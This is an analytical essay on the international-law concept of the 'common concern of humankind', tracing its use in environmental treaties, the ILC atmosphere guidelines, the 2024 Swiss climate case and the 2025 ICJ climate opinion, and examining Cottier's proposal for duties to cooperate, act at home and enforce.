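The preamble to the climate convention declares that climate change and its effects are a common concern of humankind. It does not apply that label to the climate or to the fuels whose burning warms it. A coal seam in Poland therefore remains under Polish law, although the warming from burning the coal concerns every party to the convention. The preamble also recalls each state's sovereign right to exploit its own resources and its responsibility not to damage the environment beyond its borders.

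The biodiversity convention follows the same pattern. The negotiators affirmed the common concern and immediately afterwards reaffirmed states' sovereign rights over their biological resources. Other countries have a recognised interest in the survival of a rare frog in a Brazilian forest, but the frog does not belong to humanity. Under Article 15, Brazil decides whether a foreign laboratory may collect the frog's genes.

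The plant treaty uses the label differently, applying it to the resources themselves and calling them a concern "of all countries" rather than of humankind. The drafters' reason was that farmers everywhere depend on plants from elsewhere, as potato growers in Ireland depend on a crop from the Andes. A non-binding text of 1983 had called these resources a "heritage of mankind" that should be available without restriction. In 2001 governments dropped that claim but set up a system of open exchange for 64 crops and forages. Cottier and colleagues point out that individual states remained free to decide what to do with most other crops. The sharing comes from the treaty's articles, which apply only to the crops on the list.

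In the 2003 convention, the parties express a "common concern to safeguard" intangible cultural heritage, such as songs, rituals and craft skills. Cottier and colleagues find no normative role for the phrase there. The wording is closer to the everyday meaning of a shared worry.

In the Paris Agreement, the parties acknowledge that climate change is a common concern and say in the same sentence that they "should" respect and consider their human rights obligations when they act on it. The sentence does not specify any particular cut in emissions.

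### Common concern and common heritage compared

| Point of comparison | Common heritage | Common concern |
|---|---|---|
| Object | A resource, such as minerals in the international seabed | A problem or a shared task, such as climate change or conserving species |
| Ownership | No state may appropriate the resource | Existing ownership continues |
| Sharing | Benefits of exploitation | Burdens of protection, unless a treaty also provides for benefits |
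| Institution | Joint management, for example by the Seabed Authority | None required by the label; parties create what they can agree on |
| Effect on sovereignty | Excludes national sovereignty over the resource | Leaves sovereignty in place but gives other states an interest in how a government uses it |

The entry on sovereignty is the most contested. Sánchez Castillo (2020), in *International law and the sustainable governance of shared natural resources*, finds that scholars generally agree on the need for international cooperation and on balancing the interests of the international community against national sovereignty. They disagree about what kinds of action common concern justifies. For Duncan French, it justifies collective action at the global level. Edith Brown Weiss thinks it also provides a basis for each state to act at home, and Cottier and colleagues think it can support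 unilateral measures. A government could readily accept French's view but object strongly to unilateral measures.

Common concern is also easier to adopt because states can acknowledge a problem first and negotiate over institutions later, whereas common heritage needs an agreed manager from the start. The climate and biodiversity conventions have secretariats and regular conferences because negotiators created them in separate articles. But if later talks fail, there may be no body with the power to act on a common concern.

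### The attempt to add common concern to the high-seas agreement

As early as 1989, Malta tried to extend the concept to areas beyond national jurisdiction by submitting a draft resolution to the UN General Assembly that described environmental degradation there as a common concern of mankind. The International Union for Conservation of Nature, whose members include governments and conservation groups, proposed common concern as a governing principle for conserving marine life and using it sustainably during the preparatory talks for the high-seas biodiversity agreement.

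According to Lothian, the proposal attracted little discussion. The phrase appeared briefly in some later negotiating papers but was missing from the November 2019 draft and from the agreement that states adopted in 2023.

Most of the argument over principles was about genetic resources. The United States, Japan and Russia wanted the freedom of the high seas to apply, while the Group of 77 (a coalition of developing countries) and China called common heritage the "bedrock principle". Lothian saw common concern as a possible compromise. Under it, every state would have a legitimate interest in marine biodiversity and share responsibility for protecting it. Researchers would put samples and raw data in open collections, perhaps after a period in which they could publish their results and apply for patents.

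Common concern would have been a sensible basis for conservation, but it did not settle who could profit from the genes, which was the question that divided the two camps. Developing countries would have given up a claim to a share of the benefits in return for a statement about common responsibility. Countries with deep-sea laboratories already had access under the freedom of the high seas, so they would have gained little from the new label. In the preamble to the final agreement, the parties express a desire to act as "stewards of the ocean" for present and future generations, which covers much of what common concern would have added.

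The location of a resource also affected what governments wanted. In the biodiversity talks of the 1980s and 1990s, many developing countries defended national control over species in their own forests, and common concern suited them because it left that control intact. They favoured common heritage on the high seas, where they had no territory to protect but feared that richer countries would take most of the value.

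### Which problems qualify

The treaties do not define a common concern, so scholars have proposed tests. Ahmad and Bogdanova start from the threat of a real cross-border problem that two or more states must act together to prevent or resolve. Thomas Cottier, the Swiss trade lawyer who led the research project behind their work, adds a higher threshold for a common concern of humankind, which is that the problem must be likely to damage global peace, stability and welfare.

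The first test alone is too broad. A purely bilateral pollution dispute such as the one over the Trail smelter would pass it, because Canada and the United States had to deal with the problem together. The dispute would fail Cottier's threshold, because fumes in one valley did not endanger the world. Sánchez Castillo reports that members of the International Law Commission had similar doubts about applying the label to air pollution that affects only two neighbouring states. Cottier and colleagues also write about local and regional common concerns, which helps to explain why the first test is so broad, but a common concern "of humankind" must be larger in scale.

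A local problem is harder to classify when it forms part of a global one. Soot from diesel engines may harm people across a nearby border, but it also warms the climate. Sánchez Castillo cites research that attributes almost half of global warming to short-lived pollutants such as soot and methane, and concludes that degradation of the atmosphere must be a common concern too. Ahmad and Bogdanova apply the same reasoning more narrowly, extending the label to barriers that keep clean technology out of developing countries but not to every dispute over technology transfer. Without that limit, almost any economic activity could qualify through its connection with the climate.

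**Fresh water.** Brown Weiss has argued that the availability and use of fresh water should count as a common concern. A shared river easily meets the first test, but a quarrel between two countries over one dam is unlikely to meet the second. The case is stronger for worldwide scarcity that disrupts food supplies or drives large numbers of people from their homes. The common concern would then be the shortage, and each country would keep its rights over the water in its territory. The weakness in this argument is that much of the remedy is local, such as mending pipes or changing what farmers grow, and does not depend on cooperation as limiting greenhouse gases does.

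A pandemic satisfies both tests. COVID-19 killed millions of people and led governments around the world to close borders and schools, and an infection that one government conceals can reach other countries within days. Both tests refer to threats, so an outbreak can be a common concern before it becomes a pandemic. A disease that doctors can contain in one district would normally not qualify.

An asteroid large enough to destroy a continent clearly threatens global welfare, but states may not have to act together to stop it. In 2022 NASA deliberately crashed a spacecraft into the small asteroid Dimorphos and shortened its orbit around a larger one. A single capable state might therefore be able to protect everyone.

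Cooperation would still matter in deciding what to do. In February 2025 astronomers briefly put the chance that the asteroid 2024 YR4 would hit Earth in 2032 at about 3 per cent, with possible impact sites stretching from the eastern Pacific to South Asia. A deflection that fell short could have moved the point of impact from one country to another, so the countries along that line would have had reason to demand a say. 2024 YR4 was probably big enough to devastate a city but not to endanger civilisation, so the label "common concern" fits asteroids in general better than it fits each one.

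Friedrich Soltau proposes other criteria, which Lothian applies to the high seas. The interests must involve values of global significance, the threat must be grave and potentially irreversible, and protection must require collective action. For catastrophic risks, gravity and irreversibility are better criteria than "welfare", which almost any recession reduces. These two criteria would cover a severe pandemic but not an ordinary trade dispute, however expensive.

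### Is the term too elastic?

Critics began calling the concept imprecise soon after the resolution. Jutta Brunnée (1989), in *Common Interest*, reported a recent assessment that it lacked principles precise enough to resolve environmental problems. Decades later, government delegates to the General Assembly's legal committee called it "vague and controversial", according to Sánchez Castillo, and in 2015 the International Law Commission removed it from its draft guidelines on the atmosphere.

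Part of the worry is that anything could become a common concern, and scholars have given some grounds for it. Cottier's project examined monetary stability, inequality, migration, sanctions over human rights, plastic in the oceans and low-carbon technology, and Ahmad and Bogdanova report that the doctrine proved useful in all of these areas. A test for what counts as a common concern needs to be able to exclude candidates, which is difficult if "welfare" is read broadly. Adding Soltau's requirement of grave and potentially irreversible harm would help to exclude some.

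Governments have been far more selective. Cottier and colleagues found four references to common concern in treaties in 2014, and Lothian found the same four subjects in 2021. The high-seas negotiators then declined to add a fifth. States have also usually named a specific object, such as the conservation of biodiversity, which leaves less room for expansion than a general reference to "nature" would.

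The complaint that the label does not specify what anyone must do is harder to answer. Cottier and colleagues accept that recognising a common concern does not by itself create an obligation to act on it. Other legal terms are also open-ended, but some of them are binding rules of conduct. States sharing a river, for example, must use it in an "equitable and reasonable" way, and judges can work out what that means in a particular dispute. To give common concern practical effect, a court usually has to find the duty in another article or in customary law.

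## Legal effects: from the International Law Commission to the 2025 climate opinion

Whether a government breaks the law by ignoring a common concern depends on what duties lawyers can derive from the term, and three bodies have recently had to address the question. The International Law Commission argued for years over whether it could safely use the term in a set of guidelines. The European Court of Human Rights relied on it in 2024 when deciding who could bring a climate case. The International Court of Justice used it in its climate opinion of 23 July 2025.

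### The Commission's guidelines on the atmosphere

The Commission cannot make law, but judges often cite its texts as evidence of what customary law requires. Its members therefore choose their words with future lawsuits in mind.

The International Law Commission narrowed its atmosphere project before drafting began. In comments in the Commission's *Protection of the atmosphere* (2020), the Nordic governments recalled a 2011 plan for a framework convention comparable to the Convention on the Law of the Sea. A framework convention sets aims, institutions and general duties, and leaves detailed limits to later protocols. By 2013 the Commission's members would agree only to guidelines, and on strict conditions. The guidelines would not interfere with negotiations on the climate, the ozone layer or long-range air pollution, address the precautionary principle or the liability of states, or fill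 gaps in existing treaties.

Shinya Murase, a Japanese professor, led the work as special rapporteur. In 2015 he proposed draft guideline 3, which declared that "the degradation of the atmosphere is a common concern of humankind", as quoted by Sánchez Castillo. Treaty negotiators had mostly kept the phrase in preambles, but Murase put it in a numbered guideline.

Other members were cautious. According to the International Law Commission's *Summary records of the first part of the sixty-seventh session* (2015), one member pointed out that draft guideline 3 stated a general principle, while draft guideline 4 asserted an obligation to protect the atmosphere. Another doubted that it was wise to recognise a principle before establishing its implications. Murase's report had ruled out the broadest academic interpretations, but this only partly reassured the member.

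The Commission deleted the guideline the same year. It told the General Assembly that the legal consequences of common concern remained unclear. Sánchez Castillo reports that members also saw too little support for the concept in state practice and wanted to clarify its link with *erga omnes* obligations, which states owe to the international community as a whole. The link worried them because, if the label by itself created such an obligation, a lawyer could argue that any state may bring a claim over any other state's air pollution, even if neither had joined a treaty on the subject.

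In place of the guideline, the Commission wrote in the preamble that protecting the atmosphere is "a pressing concern of the international community as a whole". It described this statement as factual rather than normative. The members had taken the phrase from their own criteria for choosing new topics, so it had no history in environmental treaties that a litigant could rely on.

### How the phrase came back in 2021

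Murase asked for the original wording again in April 2021, at the final stage of the work. According to the International Law Commission's *Provisional summary record of the 3508th meeting* (2021), he recalled a suggestion from the 2015 debate that the international community had "abandoned" common concern after 1992. Governments included the phrase in the Paris Agreement seven months after that debate. The suggestion was already doubtful when it was made, because the plant treaty of 2001 and the cultural heritage convention of 2003 both contain versions of the phrase.

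Michael Wood, a British member, answered that the Commission had dropped the phrase for another reason, to avoid unintended legal consequences. He cited the experts the UN Environment Programme convened in 1990 and 1991, who had concluded that the concept still had "no legal consequences in terms of rights and duties". If the Commission restored the words, Wood wanted the commentary to state very clearly that they had no legal implications.

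Murase reported that every state that had addressed the matter preferred "common concern" to "pressing concern". The five Nordic countries called "common concern" the more established expression, and Antigua and Barbuda supported it because the climate treaties use it. The Netherlands forwarded a report in which its advisory committee on international law found the fear of legal consequences unconvincing. Sánchez Castillo does not name the delegations that had earlier called the concept vague, so it is unclear whether any of these supporters had changed their minds. The United Kingdom and the United States objected to the project more generally, and the United States argued that the Commission should not adopt the guidelines at all.

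The outcome was a compromise. The preamble to the International Law Commission's *Protection of the atmosphere* (2021) calls atmospheric pollution and degradation "a common concern of humankind". The Commission explains in its commentary that the expression identifies a problem requiring cooperation from the entire international community, but does not create rights and obligations "as such" and does not entail *erga omnes* obligations "in the context of the draft guidelines". These qualifications are narrow, because the Commission did not deny that states might have such obligations for some other reason.

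The duties are in the numbered guidelines. States have an obligation to protect the atmosphere with due diligence (guideline 3), to have the environmental impact of certain activities assessed (guideline 4) and to cooperate (guideline 8). The United States complained that a document called "guidelines" should not announce obligations, but the Commission kept them. So the members were willing to assert duties, as long as they did not depend on the label "common concern". That phrase is also in the UN General Assembly's *Guidelines on the protection of the atmosphere*, the version its legal committee annexed to a draft resolution later in 2021.

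### The Swiss women's case

The European Court of Human Rights gave the phrase a more practical role. KlimaSeniorinnen, an association of more than 2,000 older Swiss women, argued that weak Swiss climate policy exposed its members to dangerous heatwaves. On 9 April 2024 the court's Grand Chamber held by sixteen votes to one that Switzerland had violated Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights, which protects private and family life. The judges interpreted the article as including a right to effective state protection from the serious effects of climate change on life, health and well-being.

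The judges used "common concern" earlier, when they decided who could bring the case. Under the Convention, an applicant must normally be the victim of a violation. The association was allowed to bring the case, but four women who had also applied in their own names were not, because the judges require individuals to show a particularly intense exposure and a pressing need for protection. The judges' reasons for hearing associations in climate cases included the special character of climate change as a common concern of humankind and the need to share its burdens fairly between generations. An association must still meet conditions, such as having the protection of people from climate threats as one of its purposes and being able to represent those affected.

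Switzerland's duty came from Article 8, and the common concern label affected only who could enforce it. This legal effect is limited to one regional court, which treated the label as one consideration among several. The International Court of Justice later cited the judgment for the link between human rights and the environment, but did not mention the judgment's remarks on common concern there.

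### The duty to prevent harm

The International Court of Justice's climate opinion was only its fifth unanimous advisory opinion, according to the American Society of International Law (ASIL). The UN General Assembly published the 457-paragraph text as *Advisory opinion of the International Court of Justice* (2025). The judges found duties in the climate treaties, the law of the sea, human rights law and custom. The customary duties apply most widely because they bind even states that never joined a treaty or have left one.

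The oldest of them is the duty to prevent significant harm to the environment. The judges traced it from the *Trail Smelter* award of 1941 to their 1996 opinion on nuclear weapons, where they held that states must also respect the environment of areas beyond national control. But as the Institut de Droit International's *Règles de prévention des dommages applicables aux espaces …* (2023) points out, the International Law Commission's 2001 articles on preventing transboundary harm cover only places under some state's jurisdiction or control. They leave out the high seas. In 2025 the Court applied the duty to the climate system as a whole.

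The duty arises when there is a risk of harm, before any damage has occurred. Judges assess that risk by combining the probability of the harm with its severity, so a very grave harm can call for action even if it is not the most likely outcome. The more probable and serious the harm, the more a state must do. The Court said the duty still applies where harm results from the combined acts of many states and companies, and even where it is difficult to identify one state's share (paragraph 276). It was responding to several governments that had argued, in effect, that a diffuse problem could not be attributed to any one of them.

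States must meet the duty with due diligence, which means making proper efforts without guaranteeing the result. A government that licenses a gas field, requires the operator to look for leaks and fines those who ignore them may have done enough even if a pipe later bursts. If it never inspects the field, it may be in breach before any gas escapes. The wrongful act is the government's failure to regulate, so a state can be responsible even when private companies do the emitting. The judges stressed that emitting greenhouse gases is not itself unlawful, but that granting exploration licences or subsidising fossil fuels may form part of a breach (paragraph 427).

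Paragraphs 280 to 300 list what judges should look at when they decide whether a state has been diligent:

- its laws, and whether it monitors and enforces them
- the scientific evidence, which a state must actively seek within its means
- the technology available to reduce the risk, and its cost
- international standards, including some that are not binding
- the state's wealth and administrative capacity
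- whether it has assessed the risks and, where necessary, notified and consulted other states

A rich country must do more than a poor one, and a country's obligations grow as its economy does. The Court admitted that applying the standard "may be a complex operation" but held that the question has an objective answer. A government therefore cannot settle the matter by declaring its own efforts adequate. The opinion gives no figure for how far any country must cut its emissions under this customary duty, which leaves a future court considerable discretion.

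### The place of precaution

Paragraphs 293 and 294 of the opinion limit how far governments can respond to an uncertain danger by asking for more research, as they often do. Where reliable scientific evidence shows a risk of significant harm, a state must take appropriate measures. It should not refrain from or delay preventive action because the science is uncertain. In support, the judges cited Principle 15 of the 1992 Rio Declaration, under which scientific uncertainty about threats of serious or irreversible damage is not a reason to postpone "cost-effective measures".

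They also adopted a statement from a 2011 opinion of the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea, a specialised court in Hamburg, that a state does not meet its obligation of due diligence if it disregards "plausible indications of potential risks". Fairly modest evidence is therefore enough to require some response. Where generally recognised science finds significant harm highly probable, the due diligence standard becomes more demanding for all states (paragraph 283).

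States have long disagreed about whether precaution is a rule of customary law, and the Court did not declare it one. It treated precaution as a principle that guides the interpretation of other rules and as part of due diligence, so a state that ignores a plausible risk breaches the duty to prevent harm. This goes further than the Commission's guidelines, which expressly leave the precautionary principle aside, but falls well short of a ban on activities whose safety nobody has proved. A government that has investigated a plausible risk and adopted proportionate measures can lawfully allow the activity to continue. The opinion does not explain how to tell a plausible indication of risk from a speculative one. The climate cases hardly test that distinction, because the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change has assessed the evidence for decades.

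### The duty to cooperate and its limits

Because one country's diligence achieves little if the others do nothing, the Court linked the duty to prevent harm to a second customary duty, to cooperate in protecting the environment. It based the duty to cooperate on the Stockholm Declaration of 1972, the Rio Declaration and related state practice. It added that protecting a shared resource depends on common interests and good faith (paragraphs 140 to 142). In earlier cases about rivers, the Court had found cooperation especially important where only joint action can protect the water. It reasoned that this "applies even more to the climate system", which all states share.

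Ahmad and Bogdanova had concluded earlier in 2025 that states have no general right to one another's cooperation. The opinion does not contradict them, since it covers only the environment, but there the judges gave the duty to cooperate considerable content. Cooperation must be sustained and continuous, and states must work together towards concrete emission targets or a method for determining each country's contribution. They keep some discretion over the means, but cannot present their effort as "an entirely voluntary contribution" exempt from scrutiny (paragraph 306).

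The main limit, in paragraph 304, is that states do not have to conclude treaties, though they must make good-faith efforts to arrive at appropriate forms of collective action. A government that attends the talks, explains its objections and makes serious proposals has probably complied, even if it finally refuses to sign. Boycotting every negotiation, or attending only to obstruct, would probably breach the duty.

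In paragraph 307, by contrast, the judges treat the customary duties as a standard for deciding whether existing treaties still serve their purpose and whether states must take further collective action, "including the establishment of further treaty-based obligations". Read alone, this could mean that states must sometimes agree to a new treaty. The two paragraphs are easier to reconcile if states must try to reach a new agreement when the old ones have become inadequate, even though they may fail. A court could then criticise a government for refusing to negotiate, but could not dictate the treaty's terms.

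A state also cannot escape its customary duties by leaving the climate treaties. The Court considered that a state which fully complies with those treaties, as the Court interprets them, substantially meets these duties. A state outside the treaties may also meet them through equivalent cooperation, but it has to show that it does. The United States, which left the Paris Agreement in January 2026, is now in that position.

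### Who may complain of a breach

In paragraphs 439 to 443, the Court departed from the traditional rule that only an injured state may demand an end to a breach. It held that the customary climate duties are *erga omnes*, in the sense used in *Barcelona Traction*, and that the treaty duties are *erga omnes partes*. A state owes the treaty duties to all parties to the treaty, and any party may object to a breach.

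The judges gave different grounds for customary and treaty obligations, both in paragraph 440. They reasoned that all states have a common interest in protecting "global environmental commons like the atmosphere and the high seas", so duties under customary law to protect the climate, in particular the duty to prevent significant harm, are *erga omnes*. The judges used the words "common concern" in their reasoning on the treaties, but not in this step on customary law. They recalled that the parties to the climate convention and the Paris Agreement acknowledged a common concern requiring a global response. They concluded that the obligations in these treaties are *erga omnes partes* because the treaties protect an essential interest of all states.

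| Duty | What the Court rested it on | Who may object to a breach |
|---|---|---|
| Customary duty to prevent significant harm | Earlier decisions, from *Trail Smelter* to *Pulp Mills* | Any state, because of the common interest in global environmental commons |
| Customary duty to cooperate | The Stockholm and Rio declarations, state practice, shared interests and good faith | Any state, to the extent that the duty protects the climate system |
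| Duties under the climate convention and the Paris Agreement | The articles of the treaties | Any party, because of the common concern in the preambles and the essential interest of all states |

For the customary duties, the status of a place produced the legal effects that advocates usually expect from common concern. The Court called the atmosphere a global environmental common, even though much of it lies above national territory, and attached legal consequences to that description. The same reasoning applies easily to the high seas, but it is harder to apply to a danger that does not damage a shared area.

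The Court's use of the preambles is consistent with the Commission's 2021 commentary, in which the members denied only that the phrase created *erga omnes* obligations in their own guidelines. The judges were interpreting treaties with binding articles. Georg Nolte, who had stressed that a community interest must take effect through the ordinary rules on treaties and custom, was by then a judge on the Court and joined the unanimous vote.

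### Two readings of paragraph 308

The opinion's section on cooperation concludes that "Climate change is a common concern" and that cooperation is not a matter of choice but "a pressing need and a legal obligation". Ye-Eun Uhm, who teaches international law at Ajou University in South Korea, regards this as a breakthrough. In *The ICJ Gives ‘Common Concern’ Principle Legal Teeth* (2025), she describes "common concern", which she counts eleven times in the opinion, as "diplomatic wallpaper" that the Court has turned into a legal principle by tying it to the customary duty to cooperate. She argues that defining other issues as common concerns, such as biodiversity and plastic pollution, also creates obligations.

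On a narrower reading, paragraph 308 sums up a duty that the judges had already established on other grounds. The order of the reasoning supports this reading. In paragraph 140, the judges found that the duty to cooperate is part of customary law, based on declarations and state practice, and by paragraph 307 they had finished describing its content. Paragraph 308 cites no authority and adds no further requirement. In paragraph 161, the judges list the principles that guide the interpretation of the law: sustainable development, common but differentiated responsibilities, equity, intergenerational equity and precaution. Common concern does not appear in that list or in the operative clause, where the Court states its formal conclusions.

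Another way to test the two readings is to ask which duties would disappear if the phrase were deleted from the opinion. The customary duties to prevent harm and to cooperate would remain, and so would every state's right to object to a breach. The treaty duties would also keep their *erga omnes partes* character, although there would be one fewer argument for it. The Court had previously recognised such duties under the conventions against genocide and torture, neither of which uses the phrase.

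The narrower reading is stronger, but Uhm is right that the label has some legal effect. In paragraph 285 the judges say states need to share technical knowledge because the science is complicated and climate change is a common concern. In paragraph 155 they quote the Paris preamble, which refers to common concern, to show that the interests of future generations are relevant. The label thus helps judges interpret duties and decide who may enforce them, much as it did in the Swiss case. But the opinion doesn't support the claim that calling a new problem a common concern is enough to create duties. For plastic pollution, a lawyer would still need a treaty, or evidence that the plastic poses a risk of significant harm to the environment.

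### What an uninjured state may demand

Suppose a coal-exporting country approves several very large mines without assessing their effect on the climate and has no serious policy for limiting its emissions. A distant landlocked country has suffered no loss it can trace to the exporter. An island state has lost its harbour to the rising sea. All three are parties to the Paris Agreement.

The landlocked country can invoke the customary duty to prevent harm, as any state may. As a party to the Paris Agreement, it can also invoke the exporter's duties under that agreement. It must show that the exporter failed to act with due diligence, for example by skipping the assessment. It does not have to prove that the mines have already harmed anyone, because a state can be responsible for a wrongful act even if it causes no harm (paragraph 433).

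If the complaint is sound, the landlocked country may demand that the exporter end the breach. The exporter might have to revoke the approvals, or carry out the missing assessment and regulate its emissions properly. Where circumstances require it, the landlocked country may also ask for assurances that the breach will not happen again. It may also demand that the exporter make reparation to the island state, but it cannot claim money for itself.

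Only the island can claim compensation for the harbour, and this is harder because it must show "a sufficiently direct and certain causal nexus" between the exporter's wrongful conduct and the damage. If rebuilding the harbour cost $50 million and a tribunal attributed 2 per cent of the loss to the exporter's breach, the exporter would owe $1 million. The Court accepted that responsibility can be divided among several states but gave no formula for calculating the percentage. Where the extent of the damage is uncertain, a tribunal may exceptionally award a lump sum on equitable grounds.

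The landlocked country's kind of claim is more useful than the island's against a catastrophic risk, because it is available before the harm occurs. But the country may have no court that can hear it. The International Court of Justice can decide a dispute only if both sides have accepted its jurisdiction, and in the *East Timor* case of 1995 it held that the *erga omnes* character of a rule does not remove that requirement. If the exporter has not consented, the landlocked country may be limited to protests and negotiation. It is disputed whether it could also take countermeasures, which are otherwise unlawful acts meant to make the exporter stop.

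### Use of the opinion since July 2025

In October 2025, the European Court of Human Rights drew on the opinion in a case that Greenpeace Nordic, another environmental group and six individuals had brought over Norwegian licences for oil exploration in the Barents Sea. Citing the International Court of Justice among other authorities, the judges held that a state must assess a project's emissions, including those from burning the oil abroad, before authorising extraction. But they found no violation, because Norway could still make that assessment later in the licensing process. The Dutch judges in the Bonaire case also cited the opinion. In both disputes, people or associations were suing their own government under human rights law. The opinion's more unusual contribution is the right of one uninjured state to sue another, which depends on a government being willing to use it.

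The General Assembly's vote in May 2026 is evidence that most states accept the customary duties the Court described. The eight governments that voted against the opinion are probably too late to escape those duties as persistent objectors, because the Court dates the duty to protect areas beyond national control to 1996 at the latest. They have a better argument if they accept that duty but deny that it ever covered greenhouse gases, and they can still argue this because the opinion is not binding.

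## Cottier's proposal: duties to cooperate, act at home and enforce

In the 2025 climate opinion, common concern helped judges interpret duties that came from other rules. Thomas Cottier, the Swiss trade lawyer who proposed the threshold of danger to global peace, stability and welfare, wants common concern to create duties of its own. He outlined the idea in 2012 and developed it with five co-authors in 2014. The research project he led in Bern published its findings in a book in 2021.

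Cottier, in *The Principle of Common Concern of Humankind* (2021), starts from the premise that reciprocity fails against shared threats. States that keep trade agreements get better access for their exporters, but a country that closes its coal plants gets nothing specific in return. Cottier concludes that the law has to give states other reasons to act.

The proposal consists of three duties: to cooperate, to act at home and to secure compliance by others. Ahmad (2021), in *WTO Law and Trade Policy Reform for Low-Carbon Technology Diffusion*, a book from the same project, explains how this departs from existing law. The climate and biodiversity treaties use the phrase "common concern" and set out duties separately. Under the proposal, the duties would arise from the common concern itself, so they would apply even where no treaty exists.

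| Duty | Existing law | What the proposal adds |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | Duties in particular treaties and, for the environment, in customary law | A duty for every common concern, aimed at results |
| Act at home | Duties to carry out treaties and to prevent significant harm with due diligence | A duty to tackle the problem without a treaty, and wider room for measures with effects abroad |
| Secure compliance | Countermeasures by an injured state; sanctions by the UN Security Council | A duty on uninjured states to respond to free-riders |

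### Negotiating towards results

The International Court of Justice accepts that a state may negotiate in good faith and still decline to sign a treaty. Cottier's proposed duty to cooperate is more demanding. It would require governments to consult openly, set up suitable institutions, assign tasks and carry them out on time. Ahmad describes this as more than an obligation of conduct, meaning taking part in the talks would not be enough.

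It is hard to see how a state could owe a result that depends on other states. If ninety governments negotiate sincerely and one blocks the agreement, the other ninety have not broken a duty in any ordinary sense. Cottier's proposal makes more sense as a stricter test of effort, under which a court would ask whether a government's negotiating proposals could realistically have led to an agreed division of tasks.

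The duty to cooperate would also extend to neighbouring fields of law. Ahmad notes that climate negotiators have treated trade as almost taboo, while World Trade Organization (WTO) law does not formally recognise common concern. Under the proposal, governments in either forum could not indefinitely leave the overlap between trade and climate to the other.

Ahmad and Bogdanova illustrate the duty to cooperate with human rights. A government that lacks the means to protect its people would have to give accurate information and ask for help, and others would have to respond in good faith. A government that deliberately abuses its people would have to cooperate with states that want to investigate. If it refused to cooperate, others could turn to coercive enforcement measures.

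### Homework and its effects abroad

"Homework" is Cottier's term for what a state must do within its own jurisdiction. The state must carry out the commitments it has made and, where there are none, take measures on its own initiative. How much it must do depends on its resources and on fairness between countries.

The 2025 opinion made much of this proposal redundant for the climate by finding that customary law already requires each state to use due diligence to limit its emissions. The proposal would add more in fields such as financial stability, where a badly supervised bank can damage other economies without causing the environmental harm that the customary duty covers.

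Measures that a state takes at home may also affect people abroad. Cottier (2012), in *The Emerging Principle of Common Concern*, argues that international law has traditionally required a sufficient link between a state's territory and the foreign conduct it regulates. A competition authority, for example, can act against a foreign cartel that raises prices in its home market. For common concerns, Cottier would drop this requirement and ask whether the conduct undermines the shared goal. Governments could then act against a highly polluting method of production abroad because it warms the planet, even if they could not show particular damage at home. In practice they would still need something under their control to act through, such as a market or an airport.

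The European Union used its airports in this way. From 2012 it required airlines to hold emission permits for all flights to and from its territory, including the parts outside European airspace. The US Congress authorised the government to bar American airlines from taking part, and China held up orders for Airbus aircraft. The EU cut the requirement back to flights within Europe, and in 2016 the International Civil Aviation Organization, a UN agency, agreed on a global scheme. Cottier finds the episode encouraging because it brought governments to negotiate, and Ahmad treats it as proof that unilateral action can lead to new rules. The EU's measure did speed up the talks, but the resulting scheme is weaker than what the EU had tried to impose, since it mainly lets airlines offset growth in their emissions by paying for reductions elsewhere.

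### From a right to a duty to enforce

In 2012 Cottier described the step from permission to obligation as the most difficult part of the idea. Two years later Cottier and colleagues argued for a right to take measures with effects abroad and an obligation to use the options that WTO law already allows. By 2021 the proposal had become a general duty to act against free-riders. The reason was that governments use a mere right only when it suits them politically and economically.

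In a passage that Ahmad quotes, Cottier accepts that "in many instances, action will not be suitable and possible". But he insists that states consider their options and be accountable for what they decide. This makes the duty closer to a duty to give reasons than to a duty to impose sanctions. It also varies between fields. Ahmad reports that a study of monetary policy in the same project found very little use for unilateral enforcement there.

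Any measure would have to meet several conditions:

- it comes only after cooperation and homework have failed
- the other state receives notice in advance
- its severity is proportionate to the aim
- the government acts openly, and a court can review what it does

Only deliberate free-riding would justify such a measure. For example, a rich country that blocks every negotiation to protect its oil revenue could face penalties. A poor country that cannot afford cleaner power stations should receive help instead.

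The law on countermeasures does not clearly support even such a right. The International Law Commission's 2001 articles on state responsibility allow an injured state to take countermeasures. The Commission considered whether uninjured states may also do so in the common interest, found that practice was "sparse" and involved few states, and left the question open. Ahmad accepts that the definition of an injured state would have to change for the proposal to work.

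State practice has grown since then. After Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022, the EU, the United States and other governments that Russia had not attacked froze roughly $300 billion of the Russian central bank's reserves. Many lawyers defend the freeze as a countermeasure in the common interest. But most participating states were Western or Western allies, and Ahmad and Bogdanova still called the legality of such measures debatable in 2025. The freeze also does not support a duty to act, because most countries imposed no sanctions and hardly anyone accused them of breaking the law.

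Cottier's closest precedent for a duty is the "responsibility to protect", the doctrine that other states should step in when a government fails to protect its people from atrocities. He cites NATO's 2011 intervention in Libya as its first application. However, the UN Security Council had authorised that intervention, so it is little evidence of what states may do alone. The rules on countermeasures also exclude the use of force, so a military intervention is a poor precedent for economic measures.

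### A carbon charge at the border

The EU's carbon border adjustment mechanism shows how the three duties would work together. European steelmakers need permits for their emissions. If foreign competitors pay nothing, production may move abroad and take the emissions with it, a shift economists call carbon leakage. The EU therefore makes importers buy certificates for the emissions from making goods such as steel, cement, aluminium and fertiliser. The charge has applied since January 2026, and the EU is phasing it in until 2034 as it withdraws free permits from its own producers.

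Suppose a foreign mill emits 2 tonnes of carbon dioxide for each tonne of steel, and a European permit costs €80 per tonne of carbon dioxide. Once the charge applies in full, the importer pays €160 per tonne of steel. If the mill has already paid a carbon price of €30 per tonne at home, the importer owes only €50 per tonne of carbon dioxide, or €100 per tonne of steel. The exporting country has a reason to set its own carbon price, because it can then keep the revenue.

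In Cottier's scheme, the permits and the border charge both count as homework, meaning action at home, although the border charge also has effects abroad. The charge applies to products rather than governments, so a clean mill in a country with no climate policy pays less than a dirty one there. If the EU instead put a 20 per cent tariff on everything from a state that refused to limit its emissions, that would be enforcement, because it would penalise the state for its conduct, and even shoe and furniture makers would be charged for emissions from the state's power stations.

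Cottier, Espa and Holzer (2022), in *The EU CBAM Proposal, UNFCCC and the Paris Agreement*, found the charge, as the European Commission had proposed it, compatible in principle with common concern as long as states have not agreed on a global carbon price. Their main criticism was that it treated goods from all countries alike, although the climate treaties expect richer countries to do more. The proceeds were to go into the EU's general budget. The treaties do not oblige the EU to spend the money on cleaner production in poorer countries, but Cottier and colleagues thought this would make the charge much more acceptable.

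In the introductory recitals, the Commission said it was willing to negotiate with affected countries, but the operative articles provided for agreements with them only on electricity trade. The text did not mention common concern, so the Commission had designed the leading example of Cottier's second duty without relying on his principle.

### Where trade law sets the limit

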